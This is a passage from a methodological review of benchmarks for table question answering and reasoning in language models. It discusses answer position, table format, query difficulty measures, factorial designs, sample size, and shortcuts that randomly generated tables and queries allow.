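Lei and colleagues varied the position of the answer within inputs of fewer than 4,000 tokens. ChatGPT and CodeLlama did better when the answer was near the beginning or the end than when it was in the middle, a pattern that other researchers had already found in long documents. The scores also rose and fell in waves as the answer moved through the text. Lei and colleagues suspect that the way models encode position causes these waves, but noise could also explain them. They smoothed some of their position curves with a moving average, which can make random variation look like waves.

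Column order mattered too. In an experiment with 16,000 questions, ChatGPT did better when the column to return was to the left of the filter column. A generator that always puts the filter column first would unintentionally make its questions harder.

Lei and colleagues also fixed the answer at four cells and placed the matching rows either next to each other or apart. One printed example (with five cells, not four) shows the same 30 rows twice, once with the matching rows at 13 to 17 and once with them spread from 3 to 28. ChatGPT and Yarn-LLaMA-2 both scored significantly higher when the matching rows were adjacent. The number of rows, the values and the length of the answer are the same in both arrangements, so the spacing is the only plausible cause.

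*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further with newer models. The study used real tables into which other researchers had introduced errors such as missing values and wrong formats. The model had to list the rows whose errors could affect the answer to a question. A response succeeded if it listed every such row, even if it also listed others.

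The position experiment kept the faulty rows together as a block and moved the block through five positions, from the front of the table to the back. It used 60 test items and three orders of the other rows, which makes 900 versions for each model. The spacing experiment spread the faulty rows out but kept their average position the same, because spreading them could otherwise also shift them toward the front or the back.

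| Model, answering without tools | Block at front | Block at back | Rows close together | Rows spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

All three models found the errors more often at the back of the table and when the rows were close together. Moving the errors from front to back improved results by 12 to 17 points, but by only 3 to 7 points when the models could also inspect the table with Python code.

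The result on spacing agrees with S3Eval, but the result on position agrees only in part. S3Eval's models did well at both ends of the table, while these models did worst at the front. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Looking up a value described in the query is easier than noticing that a value is wrong, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues measured whether models found errors, not whether their final answers were correct. The safest assumption for a test builder is that row position affects scores in a direction that is hard to predict. The generator should therefore place the answer at random, and in the same way at every level of the factor under study.

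### The format of the table

Researchers often don't report which text format they used for the table. Lei and colleagues compared Markdown with the "flatten" format, which writes "shelf is A" where Markdown has only the value "A" under a distant header. The flattened version did better in every setting they tried. Their explanation is that the query names a column, and in Markdown the model has to count separators to find which column a value belongs to, while the flattened text gives the column name with each value.

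The flattened version also uses more tokens per row, so a comparison can match the number of rows or the number of tokens, but not both. If the rows match, the flattened input does better despite being longer, so length can't explain its advantage and may even hide part of it. If the tokens match, the flattened table has fewer rows, which alone could raise the score. A comparison of formats should give both the row count and the token count.

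### Separating length from difficulty

S3Eval's length experiment did not determine whether a longer table is harder because it has more text or because it has more wrong candidates. Two generated logic tests that use sentences instead of tables have designs relevant to this question.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles from a list of rules, such as that every student who has passed an exam and taken a certain course may graduate. The model has to judge whether a conclusion is true, false or impossible to determine. The generator has separate settings for the number of rules in the chain, the number of "and" and "or" connections, the correct label, the topic, and the number of distractor rules, which mention some of the same properties as the real rules but change no conclusion.

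The model Qwen3-32B answered 76.7% of the puzzles correctly with no distractors (related but irrelevant rules) and 50.4% with 20. The 20 distractors also made the puzzles about 600 tokens longer. To test whether the added length lowered accuracy, Zheng and colleagues appended 600 tokens of meaningless filler to the puzzles without distractors. The model still answered 75.7% correctly, so nearly all of the drop came from the distractors' content rather than the added length.

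This control is easy to run and copy, but it has limits. Zheng and colleagues ran it only on the model that distractors hurt most. The filler was 600 tokens, which is short compared with a 12,000-token table. It was also easy to ignore because it came at the end and was unrelated to the puzzle.

A version for tables could use three conditions with the same number of tokens. The first would add ordinary prose after a short table, the second rows that clearly fail the filter, and the third rows that nearly pass it (for instance, the right city but the wrong year). If only the near misses lowered the score, longer random tables would be harder mainly because they contain more near misses.

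*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses a full factorial design. Each puzzle introduces people with attributes such as sock colour or the last music they heard. A series of statements then changes these attributes, and the question asks for the final value of one attribute of one person. The answer is always a single value, so answer length is constant.

The generator has three settings: difficulty (1 to 10), the number of statements (20 to 250), and the share of statements that concern the person in question (5% to 95%). These give 140 combinations. Thirteen of the 22 models answered 100 puzzles for each combination, or 14,000 puzzles per model, and the other nine answered 10 for each.

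The number of statements had the strongest effect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 89% with 20 statements, 66% with 50 and 48% with 100. With 250 statements, only GPT-5 (76%) and OpenAI's o3 (68%) still scored above 50%. The share of relevant statements had a less obvious effect. Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant, and better toward either extreme. This may be because a model has few changes to follow at 5% and little to ignore at 95%, but in the middle it has to follow many changes and ignore many statements.

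Although the three factors have separate settings, changing one setting can change several properties of the puzzle. Raising the difficulty adds people, attributes, possible values and conditions per statement, so a drop in the score cannot be attributed to any one of them. Making a puzzle longer adds steps as well as reading. If half the statements are relevant, a puzzle with 20 statements has 10 changes to follow, and one with 250 has 125.

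The factorial design allows a partial fix, because a 50-statement puzzle in which half the statements are relevant and a 100-statement puzzle in which a quarter are relevant both have 25 relevant statements. Comparing these two conditions keeps the number of steps the same and changes only the amount of irrelevant text.

Kaiser and colleagues also capped the input and the model's reasoning at 32,000 tokens combined, which affected results for the longest puzzles. With 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded the cap on 280 of 350 puzzles and GPT-5 on 32. Much of Gemini's decline at that length therefore reflects how much it wrote before answering. The cap may be fair for a practical comparison, but these overruns don't show whether Gemini could have solved the puzzles with a higher limit.

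### Interactions and sample size

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If 20 distractors lower a model's score by five points on short puzzles and by 30 points on long ones, no single number describes the effect of distractors. An experiment that varies one factor at a time can't detect this because it holds the other factors fixed. A factorial experiment can, if the analysis includes interactions. Kaiser and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of their three factors and left the interactions to future work, although their design would allow estimating them.

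The spacing experiment of Zhang, Fan and colleagues gives a possible example of an interaction, between the spacing of the faulty rows and their position in the table. Spreading out the faulty rows lowered Qwen Plus's score by 19 points when the rows were centred a quarter of the way down the table, 16 points at the middle and 14 points three quarters of the way down. These figures would be consistent with spacing having less effect toward the end of the table. But GPT-5 Mini's losses were 6, 13 and 5 points, which follow no simple pattern. Each figure rests on 59 test items in three arrangements, so the differences between them may well be noise.

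Scores near 0% or 100% can also hide or create interactions. Hoang tested each table size at different points in the conversation. Accuracy on the smallest tables fell from 92% to 75% to 58% as they came later, after larger tables. Accuracy on the largest tables did not fall, but it had started at 0%, so it could not have. Each combination of size and position had only about 12 answers, so even the decline on the smallest tables was from 11 correct answers to 9 to 7.

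The choice of scale also matters when scores are near perfect. In the puzzles of Zheng and colleagues, adding 20 distractors lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than one. Qwen3-32B's errors roughly doubled, while Gemini's rose from 2 to 7 out of 576. Gemini therefore looks less sensitive to distractors if one subtracts the scores and more sensitive if one divides the errors, but it made too few errors for either method to give a firm answer.

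If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a test of 500 independent questions will usually measure it to within about 3.5 points, and a test of 18 to within about 18 points. Comparing two conditions takes more questions. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% requires about 290 questions in each condition, and the same chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% requires about 1,100. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting one takes about twice as many questions per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

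A perfect score on a small sample can mislead. Hoang points out in discussing the bypass that a system with an 8.5% failure rate will still get 18 out of 18 about once in five attempts. He can say more about the bypass only because it also did well in several other experiments, totaling hundreds of runs.

The questions must also be independent, and S3Eval's 50 questions per table are not. If the correlation between questions on the same table is only 0.05, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so 1,000 questions on 20 tables give about as much information as 290 independent ones. The 900 versions in the position experiment of Zhang, Fan and colleagues come from 60 items and 21 source tables, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 900 independent questions.

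On the other hand, using the same items at every level of the factor makes the comparison more precise, because each table serves as its own control and its general difficulty cancels out. Hoang's first K rows and the moving block of faulty rows both have this advantage.

Factorial designs make good use of a limited number of puzzles. Zheng and colleagues have 960 combinations with only three puzzles in each, far too few to draw conclusions about any single combination. But each level of the distractor setting occurs in 576 puzzles, enough to detect a drop of eight or nine points, and every other factor is balanced across the levels.

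### How far a result reaches

When a researcher sets a factor, removes the confounds and finds a difference too large to attribute to chance, they can conclude that the factor caused the difference. No collection of existing tables can support a conclusion that strong. The conclusion applies to the models and factor levels tested, with the query, format and scoring rule held fixed.

Changing one property of the table at a time doesn't show how the model works internally. For example, spacing the rows apart lowers scores, but this could happen either because the model loses track of distant text or because it stops searching after it finds a few rows.

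When Hoang gave the same growing table to four models, GPT-4o mini was already failing below 10 rows, Claude Haiku 4.5 began failing between 10 and 25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 50 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro was perfect up to 25 rows, but its accuracy fell to 83% at 50, 67% at 100 and 50% at 198, with six runs at each size. An experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro that stopped at 25 rows would have shown no effect of table size.

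## What makes one query harder than another

Query difficulty has no natural unit, unlike table size, which can be measured in rows. Researchers who generate queries at several levels of difficulty, or sort existing ones from easy to hard, therefore have to use a countable proxy. They choose different proxies, and the choice affects which queries count as hard.

### Counting the parts of a query

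The simplest measure of a query's difficulty is its length. According to *IndicDBBench* (2026), a text-to-SQL benchmark in Indian languages, BIRD reports the number of tokens per query as a sign of complexity, and Spider 2.0 assigns difficulty tiers by token count. IndicDBBench uses length as one of six criteria, alongside the depth and variety of joins, filtering, aggregation and nesting (placing one query inside another).

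Many text-to-SQL researchers measure a query's difficulty by counting its joins. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), a paper on financial databases, classifies queries with up to three joins as simple, four to six as moderate and seven or more as complex. It describes this measure as an "imperfect proxy", since a three-join query that depends on unstated domain knowledge can be harder than a routine one with seven.

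Some researchers score difficulty by adding several counts. *RingSQL* (2026) gives a query 3 points for each join, 2.5 for each subquery (an inner query), and 1 for each filter, aggregation or sort. *FALCON* (2026) gives joins and subqueries a weight of 20% each, and also counts words and columns. Two such scores can rank the same pair of queries in opposite orders.

These measures can give different results even on the five-row `goods` table from the earlier worked example, which lists an item, shelf, stock and price in each row.

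| Query | Result | Words and symbols | Filters | Calculations | Nesting levels | *RingSQL* score | Numbers to add or rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT price FROM goods WHERE item = 'tilda' AND shelf = 'A' AND stock = 3` | 22 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| `SELECT SUM(stock) FROM goods` | 49 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| `SELECT item FROM goods ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 1` | qorv | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
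| `SELECT item FROM goods WHERE price = (SELECT MAX(price) FROM goods)` | qorv | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

The longest query needs the least work, because only one row contains `tilda` and a reader can find it and copy the price. The shortest query requires adding every stock figure (12 + 7 + 3 + 7 + 20). On a table of 40 rows, the same query would require 39 additions.

The last two queries both return the most expensive item, and a person would answer them in the same way. But one has a second level of nesting and more than four times the score of the other. They also differ in the number of calculations, because S3Eval's setting counts `MAX` but not sorting.

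All these measures are based only on the text of the query, but much of the work depends on how many rows each clause has to process. A generator runs every query anyway, so it could also record how many rows pass each filter and how many numbers go into each sum.

### Joins, and who does the work

There is evidence that joins make text-to-SQL harder, but it is uneven. On Spider, *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) reports 84.0% accuracy on questions whose queries have no join, 65.4% with one join and 64.3% with two, so nearly all of the drop comes with the first join. When the researchers reworded the same questions, accuracy was higher with two joins (57.6%) than with one (49.0%). On FIBEN, a benchmark whose queries have far more joins on average, they found no clear trend.

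*ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Oracle databases, uses a regression to relate GPT-4o's success or failure on 550 questions to nine features of the question and the database. Join depth had the strongest negative association. A question one standard deviation above the average in join depth had about half the odds of success, other features being equal. The number of tables in the database was a close second, but the two tend to rise together, so their order means little. The regression classified 66% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 56% for always predicting success. The nine features therefore left most of what made a question hard for GPT-4o unexplained.

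*TACO* (2026) also reports that text-to-SQL accuracy generally falls as the English question gets longer and the number of tables grows. Like the join counts on Spider, this result comes from sorting existing questions into groups that may also differ in other ways.

A measure of difficulty that works for one task may also fail for another. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), language models that read the table directly answered about 70% of simple lookup questions correctly and did much worse on multi-step questions. Text-to-SQL systems did well on multi-step questions as long as the table was fully structured, because the database did the calculating. Joins are hard in text-to-SQL partly because the model has to find the right tables and columns, whereas in an SQL execution task the query already names them.

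### Six kinds of operation

A researcher can also compare kinds of operation instead of counting a query's parts. Lei and colleagues sorted simple S3Eval templates into six types and tested four models from 2023 on each. The examples below are their sample queries, rewritten for the `goods` table.

| Type | Example on `goods` | ChatGPT | Claude | Mistral-7B | CodeLlama-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
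| Filter | `SELECT item FROM goods WHERE shelf = 'B' AND price > 20` | 79.6% | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic | `SELECT stock + price FROM goods WHERE item = 'mefu'` | 67.2% | 59.4% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Comparative | `SELECT stock < price FROM goods WHERE item = 'mefu'` | 45.2% | 46.4% | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| Aggregate | `SELECT MIN(price) FROM goods` | 38.4% | 39.4% | 28.4% | 33.8% |
| Group | `SELECT item FROM goods GROUP BY shelf HAVING SUM(stock) = 27` | 38.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 37.8% |
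| Superlative | `SELECT item FROM goods ORDER BY stock DESC LIMIT 1` | 24.8% | 41.4% | 19.2% | 28.3% |

Which question types are hardest depends on the model. ChatGPT did best on filtering and worst on superlatives, but Claude did better on superlatives than on aggregates or groups. Arithmetic was the second-easiest type for both of them and by far the hardest for Mistral and CodeLlama. If the types were successive levels of one reasoning ability, a weaker model should fail first on the types that were hardest for ChatGPT. Mistral instead failed on arithmetic while still answering some questions of every other type.

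The query types also overlap. One superlative template sorts a column from high to low and returns the first value, while one aggregate template returns the column's `MAX`. On a table without gaps, these are equivalent, as are another pair of templates for the minimum. The other four superlative templates add a step, because the model has to use the position of the extreme value to find a value in another column. Aggregate templates also differ from one another, and include counting, finding a minimum and summing a whole column. The average for each type therefore depends on how often the generator used each template.

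The sample group query that Lei and colleagues print also returns a column it does not group by, the same defect seen in their prompts. In the `goods` version, shelf B holds both mefu and piro, and either could be the answer. Some of the failures in that row may therefore be due to the ambiguous query rather than the model's reasoning.

### A score that a coin could get

All of the comparative templates test whether one number is greater or smaller than another. SQLite returns 1 for true and 0 for false, so a model that knows only the answer format can guess at random and be right half the time. Always answering 0 may do slightly better, because some templates look up the two numbers separately, and when both lookups select the same row, the comparison is false in either direction.

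The four models scored between 44.8% and 46.6%. Lei and colleagues don't state the number of questions, but all sixteen scores for the filter, arithmetic, comparative and aggregate types are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 questions. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error for 500 questions is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 500, or 2.2 percentage points, so the scores are 1.5 to 2.3 standard errors below 50%.

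None of the models shows any sign of doing better than guessing. All four scored slightly below 50%, possibly because some replies had the wrong form. If one reply in ten was "true" or a number copied from the table, exact-match scoring would mark it wrong, and guessing on the rest would give 45% overall.

These models may have been able to compare two numbers despite their low scores on the comparative questions. ChatGPT found two numbers in a row and added them correctly in 67.2% of the arithmetic questions. If it had found them as often in the comparative questions, compared them correctly, and guessed when it didn't find them, it would have scored about 84%. The difficulty may come from the form of the query, since SQL programmers seldom put a comparison directly after SELECT, or from the form of the answer. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

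Guessing rates differ by query type, and this alone can change the ranking. On a table of 15 rows, a model that knows the right column and picks a cell at random is correct about 7% of the time. For the sum of two numbers up to 1000, the guessing rate is close to zero. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by one minus the guessing rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 100%. On tables of 15 rows, ChatGPT's score would fall from 79.6% to about 78% for filters and from 24.8% to about 19% for superlatives. Its score for comparatives would fall slightly below zero, moving them from third place to last.

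The correction is rough because models rarely guess uniformly. ChatGPT, for example, counted well only when the correct count was very small or very large. It is better to design queries that are hard to guess. If a query returns five independent comparisons and the model has to get all of them right, guessing succeeds about 3% of the time, though the longer answer is also more likely to fail exact match for reasons unrelated to comparing.

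### When one more calculation makes no difference

S3Eval can also set the number of filters and calculations directly. Lei and colleagues kept the table at 15 rows and 10 columns and generated, for example, 500 questions for each number of calculations from zero to three. Accuracy went up and down as the number rose, rather than falling as they had expected. It also went up and down when they varied the other properties one at a time, and in a separate test, extra WHERE conditions did not hurt ChatGPT's performance as expected. A clear downward trend appeared only when they combined the number of columns and rows involved with the number of calculations and filters.

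Noise explains some of this. With 500 questions per setting and accuracy near 50%, two settings have to differ by about six points to stand out from chance. If each extra calculation lowered accuracy by two or three points, a plot over four settings would fluctuate much as theirs did. Combining the counts compares questions that are low on every count with questions that are high on every count, so the difference is larger and easier to detect.

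The counts themselves are probably also flawed. S3Eval counts a plus sign and a `SUM` as one calculation each, although the first adds two numbers and the second may add fifteen. ChatGPT scored 67.2% on the typical arithmetic query and 38.4% on the typical aggregate query, though each has one calculation. An extra filter is meant to make a query harder but can make it easier, because the model has another condition to check but fewer rows to sum or sort afterward.

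The combined measure may have worked because it includes the number of rows involved, which a plain count of calculations leaves out. However, its results are not enough to confirm this, because all four counts rose together. The single-property experiments were the right design for separating the effects of the counts, but they were too small or counted the wrong thing.

### Setting depth and distractors separately

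*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, which treats difficulty as two quantities. Its test problems are short stories in which people give, sell, lend or break objects. The task resembles tracking a table whose owner column changes, although the model reads sentences. For example, Arthur gives a coin to Mason, who lends it to Helen, gets it back and sells it to Amber. The model must then say who owns the coin.

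Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question. It runs from 1 to 10 and is four in this example. Environment complexity runs from 1 to 6 and controls what else happens in the story. At level 1, there is one object with a history and between five and eight people. At level 6, there are five such objects, whose histories constantly mix, and 18 to 25 people. The generator sets depth and complexity independently, which gives 60 combinations, and the test set has 80 stories for each.

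This factorial design avoids the problem that Lei and colleagues had when four counts rose together, although greater depth still lengthens the story a little. Raising the complexity level changes the number of histories, the number of people, how often the same people appear in several histories and how often objects change places, so a drop in performance from level 2 to level 5 can't be attributed to any one of these.

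Zhu and colleagues built the grid to study training. They gave small models the same amount of reinforcement learning (practice with automatic rewards for correct answers) on different parts of it. A model trained on both deep stories and cluttered ones beat a model trained only on cluttered stories by 5.5 points and one trained only on deep stories by 7.2. This suggests that following a long chain and finding the right chain are partly separate skills. But they trained each model only once and warn against relying on gaps of a few points.

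The kind of question had a larger effect. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, got 82.7% on questions that follow events forward and 26.5% on questions that work backward to a missing event or fact. The two kinds used the same stories and the same ranges of depth and complexity. Both the answer and the intermediate steps had to match the reference, so part of the gap could come from sensible steps in the wrong form. Even so, questions of depth five evidently differ in difficulty between the two directions.

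A difficulty setting affects only questions whose solution depends on what it changes. Depth had little effect on two other families of questions, which required the model to infer or transfer a rule about family relations, because these rules do not involve the objects' histories. The best small models scored between 78% and 100% on these questions across the whole grid, even when the stories were ten events deep. On the forward questions, the best model at depth 10 found a fully correct solution to only about 35%, with 128 attempts at each.

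### Plan length in real questions

People can annotate the reasoning depth of questions about real tables, where no generator sets it. For *SciTaRC* (2026), Wang, Ren and colleagues wrote 371 questions about tables in recent papers, mostly on artificial intelligence. For each question, they also wrote a plan made of five kinds of instruction: select values, compute something, test a condition, loop over a list, and return the answer. Their main measure of reasoning depth is the length of this plan, which averages 9.8 instructions and has a maximum of 27. They also counted the cells in the tables, 287 on average.

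Question length is again a poor guide to difficulty. A 33-word question about how many results improve across several settings has a plan with 13 instructions. A shorter question, at 26 words, is about which test sets have bigger models always doing at least as well as smaller ones of the same kind, and its plan has 18 instructions, with nested loops.

Plan length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty because, like the length of an SQL query, it doesn't reflect how many times a step is repeated. A loop counts as one instruction whether it runs over three models or thirty. The 18-instruction plan compares each pair of neighbouring models on every test set, so the number of comparisons depends on how many models and test sets the table has.

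GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 did best, with 76.8% each. Wang and colleagues then compared the models' accuracy on questions at the low and high ends of each measure.

| Measure | Change in accuracy from low to high |
|---|---|
| Cells in the tables | Grok 4 +0.1 points, DeepSeek-V3.2 −2.0, Gemma-3-27B −41.4 |
| Length of the plan | DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) −13.4; average model −25 to −36, depending on the prompting method |
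| Loops and conditions | Kimi-K2-Thinking +0.9, DeepSeek-V3.2 −2.6, GPT-4o −29.5 |

They conclude that long plans hurt every system, while large tables hurt mainly the weaker ones. The pattern is plausible, but the figures for individual models are imprecise. If the low and high groups each hold a third of the questions, chance could shift a difference by about 11 points either way. Grok 4's +0.1 would then be compatible with a loss of ten points, and DeepSeek's −13.4 would only just exceed that margin. The average drop across models is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

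Nobody set the length of the plans either, so a question that needed 20 instructions may also have used more technical terms or a messier table. This can make comparisons misleading. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 13 points higher on questions that needed three or more tables than on those that needed one. Extra tables can hardly make a question easier by themselves, so either the multi-table questions were easier in some other way or the difference is due to chance.

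Wang and colleagues ran one true experiment, giving four models the human-written plan along with the question. If long plans were hard mainly because the model had to devise them, this should have helped a lot. Qwen3-30B went from 44.7% to 45.3%, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 49.3% to 49.1%, and a model specialised in code gained the most, going from 21.3% to 27.5%. The questions and tables were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that carrying out the steps was a large part of the difficulty for these models. Wang and colleagues suspect that following somebody else's plan adds some difficulty of its own, which would hide some of the benefit.

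The stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 seems instead to have failed mostly by misunderstanding the question. Wang and colleagues examined 98 of its wrong answers and traced the earliest serious error to a misunderstanding of the question in 73% and to a calculation in 17%. A generated SQL query would cause few such misunderstandings, because it states exactly what to compute.

Zhu and colleagues can conclude from their grid that an additional step in the chain causes more failures, but only in stories written by their generator and with up to ten steps. Wang and colleagues' annotated tables show where current models tend to fail on questions that researchers ask about papers. That is more useful to someone choosing a model for that job, but the tables don't establish that longer plans cause the failures.

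The SciTaRC questions would allow a more direct test of table size. Deleting the rows and columns that a question's plan doesn't use would shrink the table without changing the question, the plan or the answer. Running the same 371 questions on the full and trimmed tables would show how much the extra cells hurt each model's performance. The test would use real data, and each question would serve as its own control.

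## Shortcuts that a generator builds into its data

Measures that count the parts of a query or the steps of a plan assume that every part or step affects the answer. Random generation often breaks this assumption. A query can contain a filter that removes no rows or a sort applied to a single row. A model can then take a shortcut, reaching the right answer while skipping a step the researcher meant to test.

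### Clauses that change nothing

In the worked `goods` query, the filter on price (over 10) and the filter on shelf totals (over 14) each remove shelf C, so a model can ignore either one and still give the correct answer, B 27, A 15.

This problem goes away if zanek, the only item on shelf C, has a stock of 25 instead of 7 and the threshold for totals rises from 14 to 20. The answer is then B 27, and leaving out either filter changes it. But that answer has only one row, so ORDER BY has no effect. The query tests all three clauses if zanek's stock stays at 25, the threshold goes back to 14, and the table gains a sixth item, `nembo`, on shelf D with a stock of 5 and a price of 12.

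| Query | Original table | Repaired (zanek 25, threshold 20) | With a sixth item (zanek 25, threshold 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | B 27, A 15 | B 27 | B 27, A 15 |
| Without WHERE | B 27, A 15 | B 27, C 25 | B 27, C 25, A 15 |
| Without HAVING | B 27, A 15 | B 27, A 15 | B 27, A 15, D 5 |
| Without ORDER BY | A 15, B 27 | B 27 | A 15, B 27 |

(Without ORDER BY, a database may return the rows in any order, but alphabetical order is typical here.)

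A generator can run this check automatically by executing the complete query, executing it again with each clause removed in turn, and discarding the question if any of the shorter queries gives the same result. The check catches only omitted clauses. A model that reads "over 14" as "at least 14" would still pass on the last table, because no shelf has a total of exactly 14.

Clauses that don't affect a query's result are easy to find in published examples. One S3Eval prompt printed by Lei and colleagues has six queries over the same 15-row table, five solved and one for the model to answer. In four of the six, ORDER BY has only one group to sort. The last query keeps only rows with one particular value of `huggins` and then groups them by `huggins`, so it can produce only one group. Its HAVING clause keeps groups of fewer than five rows, and this group has four, so the clause removes nothing.

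One of the solved queries can be answered without the table. It asks for the value of `tiepolo` in the group whose smallest `tiepolo` equals 62, and the reference answer is 62. Six queries are too few to show how often this happens across S3Eval, but filling templates at random is likely to produce such queries unless the generator checks for them.

For some queries, it is easy to calculate how often a shortcut gives the right answer. Suppose a query asks for the item with the largest stock among those priced over some amount. A model that ignores the price names the item with the largest stock overall, which is still correct if that item passes the filter. In a random table, where price and stock are unrelated, the chance of that equals the share of rows that pass, so if the filter keeps half the rows, the model is right half the time. The same holds for `MAX` and `MIN`.

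Questions that count as tests of addition can also require only a lookup. S3Eval has templates that sum a column over the rows where a text column equals a given string. If the text column has no repeated values, as is the default for most columns, exactly one row matches, and the sum is that row's value in the summed column.

### More conditions and extreme counts

Idle conditions may help explain two results that Lei and colleagues found surprising. In the first experiment, ChatGPT had to return a value from the row or rows where one or more text columns equalled given strings. They expected the task to become harder as they added WHERE conditions, but it did not. They suspect that the model looks for strings that occur together instead of checking each condition.

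That may be right, but the two procedures almost always give the same answer on this kind of query. When every condition is an equality and AND joins them, the correct row is the one that contains all the strings. Looking for co-occurring strings would fail only if a string appeared in the wrong column, which almost never happens with random strings. The two procedures would give different answers if a condition were negated. On `goods`, the price of the item on shelf B that is not `piro` is 15, but a model that looks for "B" and "piro" in the same row would answer 31.

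Another possible explanation is that longer queries are easier even for a careful model. Suppose a table has 15 rows, the generator takes the values in the conditions from an existing row, and each column has five equally likely values. This is only an illustration, since Lei and colleagues do not report how often values repeated in this experiment. Each of the other 14 rows then has a one in five chance of matching one condition, a one in 25 chance of matching two, and a one in 125 chance of matching three.

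| Conditions | Expected other matching rows | Chance that no other row matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 89% |

The model usually has to find and list several rows when a query has one condition, but only one row when it has three. Exact match penalises long answers, so scores could rise with the number of conditions even if the model checked every condition.

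Under S3Eval's default of single-cell answers, the problem would be different. If the columns have no repeated values, any one condition identifies the row, so a query with three conditions gives the model three ways to find it. The experiment was meant to measure how much harder it is to combine conditions, but it would not do so in either case.

Lei and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many times a given string appears in a column. It did well when the correct count was the smallest or the largest, but its accuracy was almost zero for counts in between. The pattern was the same with and without solved examples, and whether the question was in SQL or English.

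Accuracy recovers at the highest counts, so counting does not simply become harder as the number of matches grows. A model may reach the extreme counts in a different way. One is a natural default when a string seems rare. If the largest count equals the number of rows in the table, the model only needs the table's length, which it could read from the row numbers in S3Eval's Markdown tables. Lei and colleagues do not list the wrong answers, so this is a guess.

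The average score on such questions depends on which counts the generator produces. In the illustrative table above, the count is 3 or 4 about half the time, and a model that always answers 3 is right in 25% of cases without reading the table. If a column has no repeated values, every count is 1, and a model that always answers 1 gets every question right.

### What random tables have in common

These examples depend on regularities in the tables as well as the queries. S3Eval draws whole numbers uniformly from 1 to 1000, generates each column independently, and leaves no cell empty. Each choice is reasonable but allows shortcuts or hides errors.

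Evenly distributed numbers make totals predictable. Suppose a query asks which of two groups has the larger sum, and one group has five rows and the other three. The sums average about 2,500 and 1,500, and the five-row group has the larger sum about 89% of the time. A model that counts rows instead of adding values will usually be right. The same shortcut would be less reliable in a real sales table, where one very large order can outweigh fifty small ones.

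Complete tables hide errors in handling missing values. `AVG` skips empty cells, so if zanek's price were missing from `goods`, the average price would be 108 divided by 4, or 27. A model that treated the empty cell as zero would get 21.6. The two methods always agree on complete tables, so such tables would not reveal the failures that QATCH found on missing values.

When a table's columns are independent, a model cannot guess a cell from its neighbours, as a reader might guess a country from its city. But the model also never has to handle the correlations that real tables have.

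In *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering*, Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier (2025) varied this property directly. They trained small BART-based models to execute simple queries on tables of whole numbers. A setting S controls how strongly each cell depends on the cells before it in the same row. At S = 1, the earlier cells completely determine the next one. At S = 0, every value is equally likely. In between, the generator mixes the two rules in proportion to S.

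In one experiment, models were trained only on fully determined rows, with queries that look up one column by the value of another, and then tested on increasingly random rows. A model that used the design of TAPAS, an earlier system for reading tables, lost accuracy as the rows became more random. A likely reason is that in fully determined rows, a fixed rule links the value in the query to the value in the answer. The model can learn this rule instead of finding the row, but the rule fails on random tables.

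A second model stayed accurate. It differed from the first only in its attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of its input to each other. Each cell could attend only to the question and to cells in its own row or column. Since the same training data led only one of the models to a shortcut, researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether a model will learn one.

Mouravieff and colleagues also tested the effect of repeated values. The training tables have six to eight rows and columns, filled with random numbers from 0 to 999. In a table of 49 cells, there is about a 95% chance that the number in a filter appears nowhere else, so a model can find it without checking which column the query names. For the test, they overwrote 20% or 40% of the cells in new tables with a single number. Models with three designs from earlier work scored between 71% and 80% on these tables,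 compared with between 98% and 100% on ordinary random tables. With the restricted attention, they scored between 86% and 90% on the tables with repeated values.

Part of this drop may come from longer answers, since a filter on the repeated number matches several rows. The models are also small and trained only for this task, so the size of the effect does not carry over to large language models. But anyone who generates tables of random strings could easily run the test by placing some of the strings in more than one column.

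Columns also have a regularity that comes from the table's layout. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, analysed it with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. In ordinary text, the mutual information between two words shrinks as they get farther apart. Xie and colleagues assume that it falls roughly with the square root of the distance, but argue that in a table it does not shrink to zero.

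In the argument, each cell is one token and the table is written out row by row, so cells in the same column of an m-column table are a multiple of m positions apart. The two main assumptions are that all cells in a column come from the same distribution and that different columns have different distributions.

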